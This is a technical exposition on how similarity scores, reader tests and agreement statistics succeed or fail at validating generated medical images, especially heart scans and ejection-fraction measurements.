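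LPIPS scores for generated images are easier to interpret against a baseline from real ones. In *Synthetic Leprosy Image Generation Using Mask-Conditioned Latent Diffusion and Transfer Learning*, Abdulkadir (2026) generated photographs of ulcers in leprosy patients. The average LPIPS distance was 0.667 between real photographs and 0.734 between generated ones. Abdulkadir reasonably takes this as evidence against mode collapse, since a collapsed model would score well below the real photographs. But some of the generated photographs contained paper forms, card-like objects and flat grey rectangles, which the model had picked up from its training pictures. A score above the baseline can come from such objects as easily as from variety in the wounds.

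### One pixel at the edge of a ventricle

For a patient, the most important use of LPIPS is measuring how close a generated image is to the true scan, but the score is an average over the whole image. In a heart slice of 128 by 128 pixels (16,384 in all), the cavity of the left ventricle might be a circle with a radius of 12 pixels and an area of π × 12², or about 452 pixels. If a model draws the cavity with a radius one pixel too large, the area becomes π × 13², or about 531 pixels. This changes only 79 pixels, 0.5 percent of the image, but enlarges the cavity by 17 percent.

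In the example heart, whose volume falls from 120 millilitres to 50, the same error on every slice at end-systole would lower the ejection fraction from 58 percent to 51. If the cavity were also one pixel too wide at end-diastole, the ejection fraction would rise back to 56 percent, but the volumes would be about 133 and 59 millilitres.

If blood has a brightness of 0.8 and muscle 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, each of the 79 pixels is off by 0.5. The MSE is then 79 × 0.25 / 16,384, or 0.0012, and PSNR is 29 decibels. Faint grain over the whole image, with a standard deviation of 0.035, would give the same PSNR without moving the wall. As a rough comparison, when Ahn and colleagues tested five ways of rebuilding brain scans from slices 8 millimetres apart, the best reached 27.5 decibels.

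LPIPS can't be calculated from the number of changed pixels in this way, because each changed pixel also alters the activations around it, so the ring affects a band wider than itself. But in the last of VGG's five layers, an image of this size is only 8 positions across, each covering 16 pixels, so moving the wall by one pixel is a small change there. Far from the ventricle, the two images are identical and their activations nearly so, and averaging over all positions dilutes the difference near the wall. There is good reason to expect a small score, but this arithmetic only illustrates the problem, and LPIPS was not measured.

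LPIPS may also rise after a harmless change, such as shifting the whole image by a pixel, which leaves every chamber the same size. *S³-Diff* (2026), a paper on sharpening images of tissue slides, therefore also reports a shift-tolerant version of the score.

One remedy is to restrict the comparison to the part of the image that matters. *Rendering Novel Views of MRI Using 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) does this for the lower spine, fading out everything beyond the region doctors use to grade narrowing of the spinal canal before calculating LPIPS. In the heart example, a box of 40 by 40 pixels around the ventricle would raise the share of changed pixels from 0.5 percent to about 5 percent. The score would still not be in millilitres, and it would not show whether the cavity was too large or too small.

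The choice of network matters too, as it does for FID. In *UltraPIPS*, Grutman and Ilovitsh (2026) tested whether LPIPS tracks how well a program can outline the chambers in a heart ultrasound. They altered real images in steps, as if the operator had rotated the probe or changed the width or depth of the view, and compared LPIPS with the program's Dice score at each step. Across all the changes, only a handful of networks gave an LPIPS that tracked Dice better than plain pixel error. Two networks trained on ultrasound did best, but a third network trained on ultrasound was among the worst. None of the scores tracked Dice for changes in depth. The hearts became smaller on the screen, and the program still outlined them well because its training data included hearts of that size.

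They also used LPIPS as a training goal for programs that rebuild ultrasound volumes. When LPIPS used networks trained on photographs or general medical images, the programs added false fine detail, and in an ovary scan they bent the tissue between two follicles (fluid-filled sacs). The ultrasound networks caused no such visible distortion. Training on plain pixel error gave the best SSIM but blurred the grainy texture of the ultrasound, which carries diagnostic information.

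Experts can catch local faults that an average score hides. *Flexible Multi-Stack Super-Resolution of Clinical Brain MRI Using Hetero-Orientation Variational Encoding* (2026) compares two systems for sharpening brain scans. One, SegResNet, was competitive on several simulated benchmarks scored by pixel error, PSNR and SSIM. Seven neuroradiologists rated 44 cases without knowing which system made each image, and preferred the other system. Their comments on both systems described faults confined to particular parts of the anatomy.

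### Real or generated?

Those neuroradiologists rated quality, but in most tests of generated images doctors answer a simpler question, whether an image is real. Researchers often call this a visual Turing test. In *GenECG*, for example, health workers looked at 30 photographs of real electrocardiograms and 30 generated ones, one at a time, without knowing how many were real. The team used their comments to improve the generated images between rounds. This is a good way to make the images look more realistic, but it can fix only the faults that readers mention.

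Some tests show readers pairs of images, one real and one generated, and ask them to pick the generated one, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Van De Vyver, Lenz and colleagues (2025), in *Generative augmentations for improved cardiac ultrasound segmentation using diffusion models*, gave 50 pairs of heart ultrasound images to three senior cardiologists, four clinical researchers and three engineers. Five of the pairs secretly contained two real images. The group was right 56.4 percent of the time and the cardiologists 63.7 percent. The team concluded that experts cannot clearly tell the images apart. But the cardiologists' score amounts to 86 correct answers out of 135 on the 45 pairs that included a generated image, and guessing would do that well only about once in a thousand tries.

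Small tests can easily miss a reader's ability to tell generated images from real ones. One reader judging 50 pairs needs 33 right answers to beat guessing at the usual 5 percent threshold. A reader who can tell 60 percent of the time would reach that score in only about one test in four. A "no better than chance" result in a small test is therefore weak evidence that the images are indistinguishable, particularly since *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images* reports that accuracy in this kind of study is usually 55 to 65 percent. Accuracy also depends on the kind of generator. In that study, doctors recognised nearly all the images from one GAN but mistook more than three-quarters of the diffusion images for real or merely altered ones.

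When readers judge images one at a time, researchers often report how many generated images passed for real. This number has no fixed chance level, because it depends on how readily the reader calls any image real. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists judged MRI scans of pituitary tumours, half of them generated. They took 83 and 80 percent of the generated scans for real, but also 80 and 84 percent of the real ones, so their accuracy was 49 and 52 percent, about what guessing would give. The generated scans did pass the test, but showing this requires the results for the real scans too.

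It also helps to check that the reader can spot faults. Lee and Chin planted 20 generated scans with visible faults among the 100 they gave their radiologist, but with only one reader they could not measure disagreement between readers.

Even a perfect result in such a test is weak evidence that measurements taken from the images are accurate. A ventricle with a radius of 13 pixels looks as real as one with a radius of 12, because plenty of people have a ventricle that size. Even the most experienced cardiologist can't see the error without the patient's true scan. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* describes a test that gave readers more information. Four radiologists judged 320 real chest X-rays mixed with generated ones, each shown with the patient's age, sex, disease and one relevant finding. For an enlarged heart, the finding could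 be the ratio of the heart's width to the chest's, so a reader could notice if the image didn't match it.

### Heart films in seven views

The question readers are asked matters, and so does the form in which they see the image. In *AI-Based Multi-View Echocardiographic Image Synthesis using Dynamic Shape Control*, Freitas, Balinisteanu and colleagues (2026) generated heart ultrasound films in two stages, starting from 1,000 computer models of beating hearts. They cut through each model to simulate seven standard views. First, a network turned each cross-section into a realistic ultrasound frame, one frame at a time. Then a network trained on real ultrasound films rebuilt the whole sequence. The team masked the areas around the valves, so the network had to fill them in from the surrounding frames.

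The second stage made the motion smoother but FID worse, even though Freitas and colleagues calculated FID with features from an ultrasound network. Two cardiologists then judged single frames and whole sequences, 70 real ones and 70 from each stage. The table shows how many they called real.

| | Single frames | Whole sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 79.3% | 95.7% |
| Generated, after stage 1 | 66.4% | 2.1% |
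| Generated, after stage 2 | 77.9% | 57.9% |

The first stage alone had the better FID, but its films fooled the cardiologists only 3 times out of 140. FID calculated from images can miss an improvement in motion, which may explain the disagreement.

The cardiologists judged single frames from the second stage to be real about as often as real frames. With sequences, they accepted 58 percent of the generated films as real, compared with 96 percent of the real ones. Freitas and colleagues suspect the gap comes from the computer models, which have few time steps per beat and a limited range of movement. Both cardiologists were members of the team, and the generated samples came from nearly ideal probe positions, so a test with outside readers and ordinary scans might go differently.

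Single frames are a weak test for a heart. Stills from the PhaseFlow3D version whose hearts hardly contracted would probably look realistic, and even its films might pass for those of a patient with a very weak heart. Freitas and colleagues' experiment did not test realism and function together either. Their computer models had known ejection fractions, from 30 to 80 percent, but the team checked the finished images' anatomy with a score for spatial structure, which was similar after both stages. The second stage rebuilds the whole film, and a small change in the position of the heart wall could alter the ejection fraction without making the film look any less real.

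### A reader test that falls short of clinical validation

Abidalkareem, Ibrahim and Zhuang (2026) are unusually frank about this limit in *Diffusion-augmented contrastive learning for diabetic retinopathy severity classification*. They generated photographs of the retina, at the back of the eye, with chosen grades of diabetic damage to its blood vessels. Two ophthalmologists examined 100 of these images per grade and identified 41.3 percent as generated, which the team takes as a sign of strong visual realism. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many real photographs the doctors also called generated. They were doing little better than guessing if that share was 40 percent, but were good at spotting the generated images if it was 4 percent, as with the cardiologists and the real heart films.

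Abidalkareem and colleagues do not treat this result, or their FID of 24.3, as definitive clinical validation. A separate program assigned 89.4 percent of the images to the intended grade, which they also describe as a consistency check. The disease's grade depends on small lesions such as tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and new vessel growth, but no one marked these on the generated images or measured whether doctors agreed about them. The team also kept the generated images out of their classifier's labelled training data, so an image showing the wrong grade could not add a wrong label.

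They write that a stronger study would need independent retinal specialists to grade a blinded sample of the images and record which lesions each one showed. The researchers would then calculate how well the specialists agreed. An equivalent study of heart films would have cardiologists trace the ventricle at end-diastole and end-systole without knowing which films were generated. Researchers could then compare the resulting volumes with those from the patient's real scan or, for simulated hearts like those of Freitas and colleagues, with those of the underlying computer models.

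## Tests with known errors: what similarity scores notice and miss

A researcher who knows the heart's true anatomy can compare volumes directly, but most generated images have no known right answer. One way around this is to damage real images on purpose, so that the researcher knows exactly what is wrong and can see which scores change. Another is to train a generator on simulated images whose statistics the researcher chose, then check whether its output has the same statistics.

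A known error matters because checking one automatic score against another can be circular. While developing M3-Score, Nishankar and colleagues measured how far 500 generated brain slices lay from real ones and compared the results with those of an anomaly detector, a program that learns what real slices look like and flags odd ones. When the distances used features from RadioDINO, the medical network, their correlation was 0.74 with a detector that also used RadioDINO and 0.14 with one that used Inception. Distances based on Inception showed the reverse pattern, with a correlation of 0.65 with the Inception detector and 0.16 with the RadioDINO detector. The measures agreed when they shared features, whether or not they were right, so the team stopped using this test to choose between networks.

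### Designing the damage

*The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis* (2026) describes a careful test design for X-rays and CT scans. The researchers divide the patients into three groups, with no patient in more than one. The first group supplies the reference images, the second the images to damage, and the third the images to plant as copies. In some tests, the researchers damage the images by shifting the brightness, lowering the quality, breaking the continuity between CT slices, or deforming the chest or a single organ. In others, they leave every image intact but alter the collection by removing part of its variety or adding exact or near copies.

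They test each fault separately, because two faults together can move a score in opposite directions, and a score that reacts to both might then look insensitive. They repeat every X-ray comparison 20 times, with 1,024 unchanged and 1,024 altered images each time. CT comparisons using measures that need more computation are repeated 10 times, with 100 images of each kind. The repeats show how much a score varies by chance, which a researcher has to know before treating any change as a reaction to a fault.

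The same approach works for scores that compare an image with its own original. *A Study of Why We Need to Reassess Full Reference Image Quality* compares one MRI scan with five altered copies: one with more contrast, one with a different brightness, one with a hole, one with added noise and one with JPEG compression. PSNR is the same for all five, even though a doctor could easily read the brighter scan and the hole might have removed a tumour.

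### Noise and blur

Random noise and blur are the easiest faults to add, and nearly every score detects them. Nishankar and colleagues added increasing amounts of each to 500 real brain slices and calculated ten scores, including FID, KID, LPIPS, SSIM and PSNR. Eight of the ten ranked the levels of damage perfectly, and the other two came close. Showing that a score worsens with noise is therefore weak evidence for choosing it.

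Moderate blur and light noise both gave a PSNR of about 28 decibels, but their precision differed widely. Precision is the share of altered images that still lie close to some real image in a network's features. It was 0.384 for the noisy slices and 0.006 for the blurred ones. Blur removes the fine texture of brain tissue, while light noise leaves some of it visible. Neither PSNR nor precision measures whether a doctor could still find the edge of a tumour.

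### Damage in one place

Modern generators rarely add noise to a whole image. A more realistic error affects only one small structure. Nishankar and colleagues cite evidence that most standard scores are insensitive to distorted tumour boundaries, and that these scores rank generators differently than a test of how well a program can outline structures in their images. The second point is hard to test because generated images come without correct outlines. One workaround is to train another network to predict the Dice score an outline would get if compared with an expert's. Because this prediction is itself a model's output, a small change in it is weak evidence.

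The team then tested whether M3-Score is especially sensitive to changes in tumours. They used real brain MRI slices on which experts had marked the tumour. In one set they added noise inside the tumour, and in another they added the same noise to a healthy area of the same shape and size, usually its mirror image on the other side of the brain. If the ratio of a score's responses to the two sets is 1, the score is equally sensitive to noise in tumour and healthy tissue.

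At higher noise levels, the ratio for M3-Score was between 1.4 and 1.8, while for scores that used Inception's features it stayed between 1.03 and 1.10. When the team ran M3-Score's formula on Inception's features, the ratio was still about 1.1, so the difference came from the medical network rather than the formula.

These results have several weaknesses. At the lower noise levels, M3-Score was zero, while the Inception scores still registered some damage. At the lowest level where the ratio could be calculated, its 95 percent confidence interval was 0.94 to 2.14, which includes 1. When the team blacked out the whole region, no score had a ratio above about 1.3. Blacking out is also unrealistic, because a generator that misses a tumour usually paints healthy-looking tissue in its place, which should be harder to detect than a black patch. Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that their test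 does not establish whether M3-Score would detect a missing or invented tumour.

The team also placed a black square of 64 by 64 pixels in the middle of each real slice and compared these slices with the untouched ones. FID was 212.7 for the slices with the square and 68.4 for images from the team's diffusion model. The M3-Score distance, however, was lower for the slices with the square (0.044) than for the generated images (0.073). The team regards this as robustness because, in its view, FID is too sensitive to an artefact that has nothing to do with disease. But the square hides whatever was in the middle of the brain, and a score that ranks these images above complete generated ones would be a poor guide to choosing scans for diagnosis. FID's higher value for the slices with the square seems more sensible here, even if it comes from sensitivity to sharp edges rather than to anatomy.

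Features can also mislead about larger differences. CMMD uses features from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. It rated generated chest CT slices as closer to real brain MRI (0.664) than brain MRI slices generated by a weaker model (0.737). FID and M3-Score both rated the chest slices as further away. The comparison is imperfect because the weaker model was trained on a different type of MRI from the reference images.

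### Copied patients

Memorisation can improve a similarity score, because the copies are excellent images. A generator that reproduced its whole training set would have an FID of zero against that set. Partial copying also improves the score. Suppose real patients have a mean ejection fraction of 55 with a standard deviation of 10, and generated hearts have a mean of 45 with the same standard deviation. The Fréchet distance between them is 10², or 100. If the researcher replaces half of the generated hearts with copies of real ones, the mean rises to 50 and the standard deviation to 11.2, and the distance falls to about 26, even though the remaining generated hearts are no more accurate.

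M3-Score reports three numbers to avoid this confusion. The first is a fidelity distance, which serves the same purpose as FID. The second, the memorisation rate, is the share of generated images that are closer to their nearest real image than real images typically are to their own nearest real neighbours. The third, coverage, is the share of real images that have a generated image at least as close as their fifth-nearest real neighbour. Nishankar and colleagues take the three numbers from different depths of the RadioDINO network.

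To test the similarity scores, Nishankar and colleagues replaced part of the diffusion model's output with real slices, altered with noise too faint to see. The table shows their results. For comparison, its last row covers real slices from people who were not in the reference set.

| Set compared with 500 real slices | Fidelity distance | Memorisation rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, no copies added | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.384 |
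| 10% copies | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.674 |
| 20% copies | 0.047 | 0.210 | 0.810 |
| 30% copies | 0.035 | 0.308 | 0.906 |
| 50% copies | 0.017 | 0.506 | 0.982 |
| Real slices from other people | 0 | 0.478 | 0.970 |

The fidelity distance improved fourfold as the team added copies, which follows from the formula. Scores of this type, which include KID, square the gap between two averages. If a share f of the images are copies, the gap shrinks to (1 − f) of its former size and the score to (1 − f)². When half the images are copies, the predicted score is 0.25 × 0.073, or 0.018, and the team measured 0.017. Changing the feature extractor would not fix the problem, because the rule doesn't depend on the features.

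Coverage improved as well, and with half copies it was slightly better than for real scans of new people. Only the memorisation rate worsened, and it closely tracked the share of copies. But in the last row, real scans of other people, which contain no copies, had a rate of 0.478, almost the same as the set that was half copies. The threshold is the median distance between real neighbours, so about half of any new real scans will fall below it. A perfect generator would therefore also score about 0.5, and the rate alone would not distinguish it from a generator that copied half its output.

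The diffusion model's rate of 0.010 still means that at most about 2 percent of its output could be exact copies of real scans, because such copies would pass the threshold about half the time, even if the originals were not among the 500 reference slices. The rate also means that the generated slices lie further from real slices than real slices lie from one another, which is a failure of fidelity. The planted copies were nearly exact, so the test does not show whether the rate would detect a generator that reproduced a patient's anatomy with, for example, different contrast.

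Other researchers measure copying with networks built for the purpose. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025) passes real and generated images through a network trained to recognise copied pictures and uses the 95th percentile of their similarities as the memorisation score. Another method trains the network on the same images as the generator, because a network from a different field may miss what matters in scans. The 95th percentile is a questionable choice for privacy. If each generated image has one similarity value and 300 of 10,000 images are copies, the copies all lie above the 95th percentile and hardly affect it, yet a hospital that released the set would be releasing 300 real scans.

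A score for each image avoids this. *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage* (2026) describes one for MRI. The researchers repeatedly draw two subsets of the training images, measure how similar the subsets are, and use the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these similarities as the baseline. A generated image with similarity s then gets

MI = (s − μ) / σ

Suppose the baseline mean is 0.60 and its standard deviation is 0.02. An image with a similarity of 0.64 has an index of 2, which is a reason to compare it with its closest training scan. The researchers also convert the index to a scale from −1 to 1 with the function −tanh(MI), where values near −1 indicate possible copying. An index of 2 becomes −0.96 and an index of 5 becomes −0.9999, so the scale is convenient for flagging images but cannot rank the most suspicious ones. The baseline comes from ten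 draws, so its standard deviation can easily be off by a quarter.

### Missing kinds of case

In mode collapse, the opposite problem, every generated image may be new and realistic, but some patients have no counterpart in the output. Researchers often look for it with recall, the share of real images that lie near a generated one. Coverage is similar, but "near" depends on the spacing between real images in coverage and between generated images in recall, so the two measures can give opposite results.

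Suppose six real patients have ejection fractions of 40, 45, 50, 55, 60 and 65, and a model generates hearts at 42, 43, 57 and 58. In this simplified example, each generated heart covers the range out to its nearest generated neighbour. That neighbour is always 1 point away, so no heart's range includes a real patient and recall is 0. If the researcher deletes the hearts at 43 and 58, the remaining two are 15 points apart. Each then covers 15 points in either direction, and together they include all six patients, so deleting half of the images raises recall from 0 to 100 percent.

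Coverage is the share of real patients with a generated heart within 5 points, the distance to the next real patient. Four of the six have one, both before and after the deletion. If the model instead produced no weak hearts, leaving only the generated hearts at 57 and 58, coverage would fall to two out of six while recall would stay at 0.

Nishankar and colleagues found the same reversal in real features. As they deleted up to 80 percent of their generated brain slices, recall rose from 0.086 to 0.308, and it tended to rise at all twelve depths of the network. This is a useful warning, because researchers commonly use recall to diagnose generators. Coverage fell from 0.384 to 0.152, but this is less impressive than it looks, since deleting generated images cannot cover any more real patients and so could not have raised the score.

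The team deleted slices in random order, which thins out every kind of case equally. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of sample size than of mode collapse, the fault that worries hospitals. Removing all the large tumours, or all the weak hearts, would have imitated mode collapse better.

Coverage also depends on more than variety. The weaker brain MRI model had a coverage of 0.002, or one of the 500 real slices. It may well have produced a wide range of brains, but its images were of a different MRI type and lay too far from nearly all the real ones to cover them. When coverage is low, a researcher still has to find out whether cases are missing or all the images are slightly off.

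A program that outlines structures in each generated image is unlikely to detect copying or mode collapse. A copied scan is easy to outline, and if the generator leaves out some types of case, the program has no images of them to check.

### Simulated images with known statistics

Damaged real images show which faults a score can detect, but not which faults generators make. Kelkar, Gotsis and colleagues (2022) studied that question in *Assessing the ability of generative adversarial networks* by training a GAN on simulated images. The images came from stochastic image models, which produce random images with known statistics, so the researchers could calculate what a perfect generator would produce.

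The GAN's images looked good and matched several basic first- and second-order statistics. First-order statistics describe single pixels, such as their average brightness across the set, and second-order statistics describe pairs of pixels, such as how strongly neighbours vary together. But the GAN did not correctly learn several per-image statistics, which are properties of each individual image. Nishankar and colleagues report that its FID was favourable.

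Suppose, for example, that the recipe puts exactly ten bright spots in every image, while the generator's images have between five and fifteen, with an average of ten. The average brightness at each pixel would be the same in both sets, and neighbouring pixels would vary together in almost the same way. Yet most of the generated images would have the wrong number of spots. Ejection fraction is also calculated separately for each film, and errors in individual films matter because doctors treat individual patients.

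This experiment tested only one type of GAN, now several years old, on simulated pictures much simpler than images of hearts. Newer generators may learn such rules better. The same method would work for them, and the computer models of hearts used by Freitas and colleagues are a suitable starting point because their ejection fractions are known.

### Tumours that appear or disappear

By 2018, some researchers were warning that a generator can make clinical errors because it is doing what its training rewards. CycleGAN, for example, is a popular model for translating one type of scan into another. It can learn from two unrelated collections, such as one type of MRI scan from some patients and another type from others, so it has no correct output to compare against for any patient. Its training instead rewards output that, as a collection, is hard to distinguish from the target collection.

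*Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) describes what happens when the source and target collections contain different proportions of sick people. Suppose half of the source patients have a tumour but only a tenth of the target patients do. If the model keeps every tumour, half of its scans will show one, too many to match the target. To match it, the model must remove the tumour from the scans of four out of every five patients who have one. If the target collection has more tumours than the source, the model can match it better by adding tumours to scans of healthy people.

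FID also favours the model that erases tumours. Take a single feature that is 1 for a scan with a tumour and 0 for a scan without. The target collection has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The output of the model that preserves tumours has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its Fréchet distance is 0.4² + 0.2², or 0.20. The output of the model that erases tumours matches the target's mean and standard deviation, so its distance is zero. FID did not distinguish a useless program from a good one in the earlier example of the shuffled hearts, but here it ranks the harmful model first.

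The review *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), which covers cancer imaging, reports that CycleGAN's generator learned to hide features of the source image in its output, which arguably helped its images pass the network trained to detect fakes. Pix2pix, which learns from pairs of scans of the same patient, was more stable, though it probably still invented some features. One remedy the review describes is to mark the tumours in the training scans and penalise changes to them, but this can only protect marked features.

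Cohen and colleagues recommended that doctors should not interpret translated images directly. Their argument concerns models that are rewarded in training for matching a collection of images, whereas many newer systems learn from paired scans without that reward. But a team that trains several of these newer systems and keeps the one with the lowest FID is still selecting for a match to a collection. If tumours are more or less common in the test patients than in the reference collection, the chosen system may be the one that adds or removes tumours in the most patients' scans. A team can check for this directly by marking the tumours on each patient's real and translated scans and counting how many appeared or vanished.

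## Measurement agreement for heart chambers

Researchers can count the tumours that a generator adds or removes, but a heart chamber is always present, so they check its volume instead. They measure the chamber on the generated image and on the same patient's real scan, then compare the two volumes. The difference depends partly on the measurement itself, since even two cardiologists rarely get the same volume from the same real scan.

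### From outlines to volumes

Measuring a ventricle starts with tracing the inner surface of its wall. Ridges of muscle cover this surface, and thicker columns called papillary muscles stick out into the cavity. Readers of MRI scans usually include this muscle in the blood volume, as they did in *Assessment of Left Ventricular Ejection Fraction Calculation on Long-axis Views*. A reader who excludes it gets a smaller volume from the same image, so two readers' volumes are comparable only if they use the same convention.

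In MRI, the volume is summed over a stack of slices, and the hardest slices to judge are at the base of the ventricle, where it meets the atrium. The base moves towards the tip as the heart contracts, so a slice that cuts through the ventricle at end-diastole may cut through the atrium at end-systole. Wrongly including a basal slice 8 millimetres thick with an area of 12 square centimetres adds 9.6 millilitres to the end-systolic volume. *Precision measurement of cardiac structure and function in cardiovascular magnetic resonance* (Davies, Augusto and colleagues, 2022) describes software that finds the plane of the mitral valve, which separates the left atrium from the left ventricle, from two lengthwise views of the heart. The software discards everything on the atrial side of that plane, so readers don't have to judge where the ventricle ends.

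Ordinary two-dimensional ultrasound provides no stack of slices. The operator instead records two lengthwise views from near the tip of the heart, one showing all four chambers and one showing the two on the left, and the reader traces the ventricle in both. The biplane disc method, also called Simpson's biplane method, treats the ventricle as a pile of 20 discs of equal thickness. Each disc is an ellipse, with one diameter (a) from the first view and the other (b) from the second. If L is the length of the ventricle, then

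volume = sum over the 20 discs of (π / 4) × a × b × (L / 20)

For example, a disc 4.8 centimetres across in one view and 4.4 in the other, in a ventricle 8.5 centimetres long, contributes about 7 millilitres. If the operator's view misses the tip of the heart, the ventricle looks shorter than it is and the calculated volume is usually too small. A reader with only one view has to assume every disc is a circle.

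### How a small outline error grows

Suppose a ventricle holds 150 millilitres at end-diastole and 60 at end-systole. Its ejection fraction (EF) is 90 / 150, or 60 percent. Suppose a generator then draws the end-systolic cavity 5 percent too large in every direction, which is one millimetre for a cavity with a radius of 2 centimetres. Volume grows with the cube of length, so the end-systolic volume becomes 60 × 1.05³, or 69.5 millilitres, and the EF falls to 53.7 percent.

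The effect on EF depends on how the errors at the two moments combine. If e_d and e_s are the fractional errors in the end-diastolic and end-systolic volumes, then

measured EF = 1 − (1 − true EF) × (1 + e_s) / (1 + e_d)

When the end-diastolic and end-systolic volumes have the same percentage error, the errors cancel, and the ejection fraction (EF) is correct although both volumes are wrong. When the errors have opposite signs, their effects on the EF add up.

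The factor (1 − true EF) makes EF more sensitive to measurement errors in weak hearts. The same 5 percent error at end-systole lowers an EF of 60 percent to about 54 percent, and an EF of 30 percent to about 19 percent. If both volumes have independent random errors of 5 percent, EF varies by about 3 percentage points in the stronger heart and about 5 in the weaker one. Weak hearts are also the ones for which doctors use EF to choose treatment.

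### Bias, limits of agreement and intraclass correlation

For each patient, a researcher subtracts the EF measured on the real scan from the EF measured on the matching generated image. The average of these differences is the bias. A negative bias means that the generated images underestimate EF on average. Positive and negative differences can cancel in the bias, so researchers also report the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the differences, ignoring sign. They call it the mean absolute difference when they treat neither measurement as the truth.

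Neither number gives the range of errors to expect in individual patients. The statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman proposed the limits of agreement for that:

limits of agreement = bias ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

Suppose the mean difference in ejection fraction (EF) is −3 points with a standard deviation of 6. The limits of agreement are −3 ± 11.8, or −14.8 to 8.8. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95 percent of patients fall in that range, so a patient with a true EF of 55 could plausibly get any reading from 40 to 64. The mean absolute error in this example is about 5.4 points, which makes the agreement look much better than the limits do.

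The limits are estimates. With 50 patients, each limit in this example has a 95 percent margin of error of about 3 points, so the lower limit could be anywhere from −18 to −12. A comparison on ten or twenty patients gives only a rough idea of the worst errors.

Researchers usually draw a Bland–Altman plot, in which each patient is a dot, with the average of the two measurements on the horizontal axis and their difference on the vertical axis. The plot can reveal errors that don't affect the bias. For example, if the real EFs average 55 with a standard deviation of 10, a generator that gives every patient an EF of 55 has zero bias. But its dots form a sloping line, because it overestimates low EFs and underestimates high ones, and its limits of agreement are about −20 to 20. Models that fill in missing information from other patients are likely to make a milder version of this error.

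The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) compares the errors with the natural differences between patients:

ICC = variance between patients / (variance between patients + variance of the measurement errors)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 1 when the measurements agree perfectly and near 0 when the errors are much larger than the differences between people. But the same measurement error gives different ICCs in different groups. If the errors in ejection fraction (EF) have a standard deviation of 5 points, the ICC is 0.90 among patients whose EFs have a standard deviation of 15 points, and 0.50 among healthy people whose EFs have a standard deviation of 5 points. A team can therefore raise its ICC by adding a few very sick patients to the test set.

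An ICC can be high even when the measurement error is large. In *Routine echocardiographic measurements in clinical practice*, two readers of ultrasound scans reached an ICC of 0.978 for end-diastolic volume, which the paper describes as near-perfect agreement. Yet the minimal detectable change, the smallest difference between two measurements that chance would rarely produce, was 28 millilitres. An ICC helps show whether a measurement can rank patients, but a doctor needs the error in millilitres.

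### Correlation and group averages

Pearson correlation is a worse guide to agreement than the ICC, because it measures only how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Suppose three patients have end-diastolic volumes of 100, 150 and 200 millilitres, and a generator makes every chamber 30 percent too small, giving 70, 105 and 140. The correlation is exactly 1, even though the average error is 45 millilitres. If the end-systolic volumes are also 30 percent too small, every EF is still correct. The ICC has two main versions. For these patients, the consistency version, which ignores a constant offset, is 0.94, and the absolute-agreement version is 0.62. Because the two can differ this much, a paper that reports an ICC needs to name the version.

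Two measurements can also correlate highly and still differ enough to matter for treatment. *Methodological discordance between apical four-chamber and biplane Simpson's method* compares EF measured from the four-chamber view alone with EF measured from the four-chamber and two-chamber views together in 1,022 ultrasound studies. The correlation was 0.878 and the bias was only 0.11 points, but the limits of agreement were −13.5 to 13.7 points. With a cut-off of 40 percent, the single-view method identified only 76 percent of the patients whose EF was reduced according to the two-view method. These images were all real, so EF measured from generated four-chamber views alone would have the same problem even if the images were perfect.

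Comparing the mean EFs of generated and real hearts is another common shortcut, but it can miss large errors in individual patients. If a generator makes half the patients' EFs 15 points too high and the other half 15 points too low, the means are identical. A team that tests only the means will find no statistically significant difference and wrongly conclude that the generated and real hearts agree.

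A test can also give a non-significant result because it includes too few hearts. With 50 real and 50 generated hearts, and a standard deviation of 17.1 points as in Seyfarth and colleagues' real data, the means must differ by almost 7 points to reach significance. A generator whose hearts pump 5 points too weakly on average would pass the test about 70% of the time.

A significance test can also mislead by detecting a difference too small to matter. In *Reproducibility assessment of biventricular strain derived from Long-Axis feature tracking*, the same volunteers had MRI scans at four sites. Their median EF ranged from 55.7 to 59.3 percent across the sites, a significant difference (p = 0.002). Yet all the sites were equivalent within the previously published tolerance for EF. The test measures the strength of the evidence that a difference exists, but a researcher validating images needs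 to know whether the difference is small enough to accept.

### How much readers and repeat scans differ

It is unreasonable to hold generated images to a stricter standard than real ones, so researchers need to know how much measurements on real scans vary. MRI is the usual benchmark. Puntmann, Valbuena and colleagues (2018), in *Society for Cardiovascular Magnetic Resonance (SCMR) expert consensus for CMR imaging endpoints*, call it the reference standard for the volumes of both ventricles.

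*Fully automated analysis of cardiotoxicity surveillance echocardiograms* (Dowsing, Menacho and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on ejection fraction (EF). Some cancer drugs can weaken the heart, so doctors scan patients repeatedly and may interrupt treatment if EF falls by 10 percentage points or more. The team gave 60 such patients two ultrasound scans within an hour, with the same operator and machine. Four experts and one program then measured all the scans, with no indication of which ones came from the same patient.

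The experts' two readings of a patient's EF differed by 6.6 points on average, although the heart cannot have changed much in an hour. In 20.6 percent of pairs, the readings differed by at least 10 points, which is enough to suggest heart damage that had not happened. The program's readings differed by 3.6 points on average, and by at least 10 points in 5.1 percent of pairs. In the 48 patients who had repeat MRI scans on the same day, the MRI readings differed by 2.0 points on average. If the differences follow a bell curve with no bias, these averages correspond to limits of agreement of about ±16 points for the experts, ±9 for the program and ±5 for MRI. Ordinary follow-up scans, with another operator or machine, would probably vary more.

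According to *Comprehensive reference ranges for cardiovascular magnetic resonance*, ejection fraction measured by MRI can vary by about ±9 percentage points between two scans of the same person. The range shrinks to about ±4.5 when one reader analyses the second scan and checks that the base of the ventricle is outlined in the same way as in the first. Much of the apparent change between scans therefore comes from inconsistent outlines.

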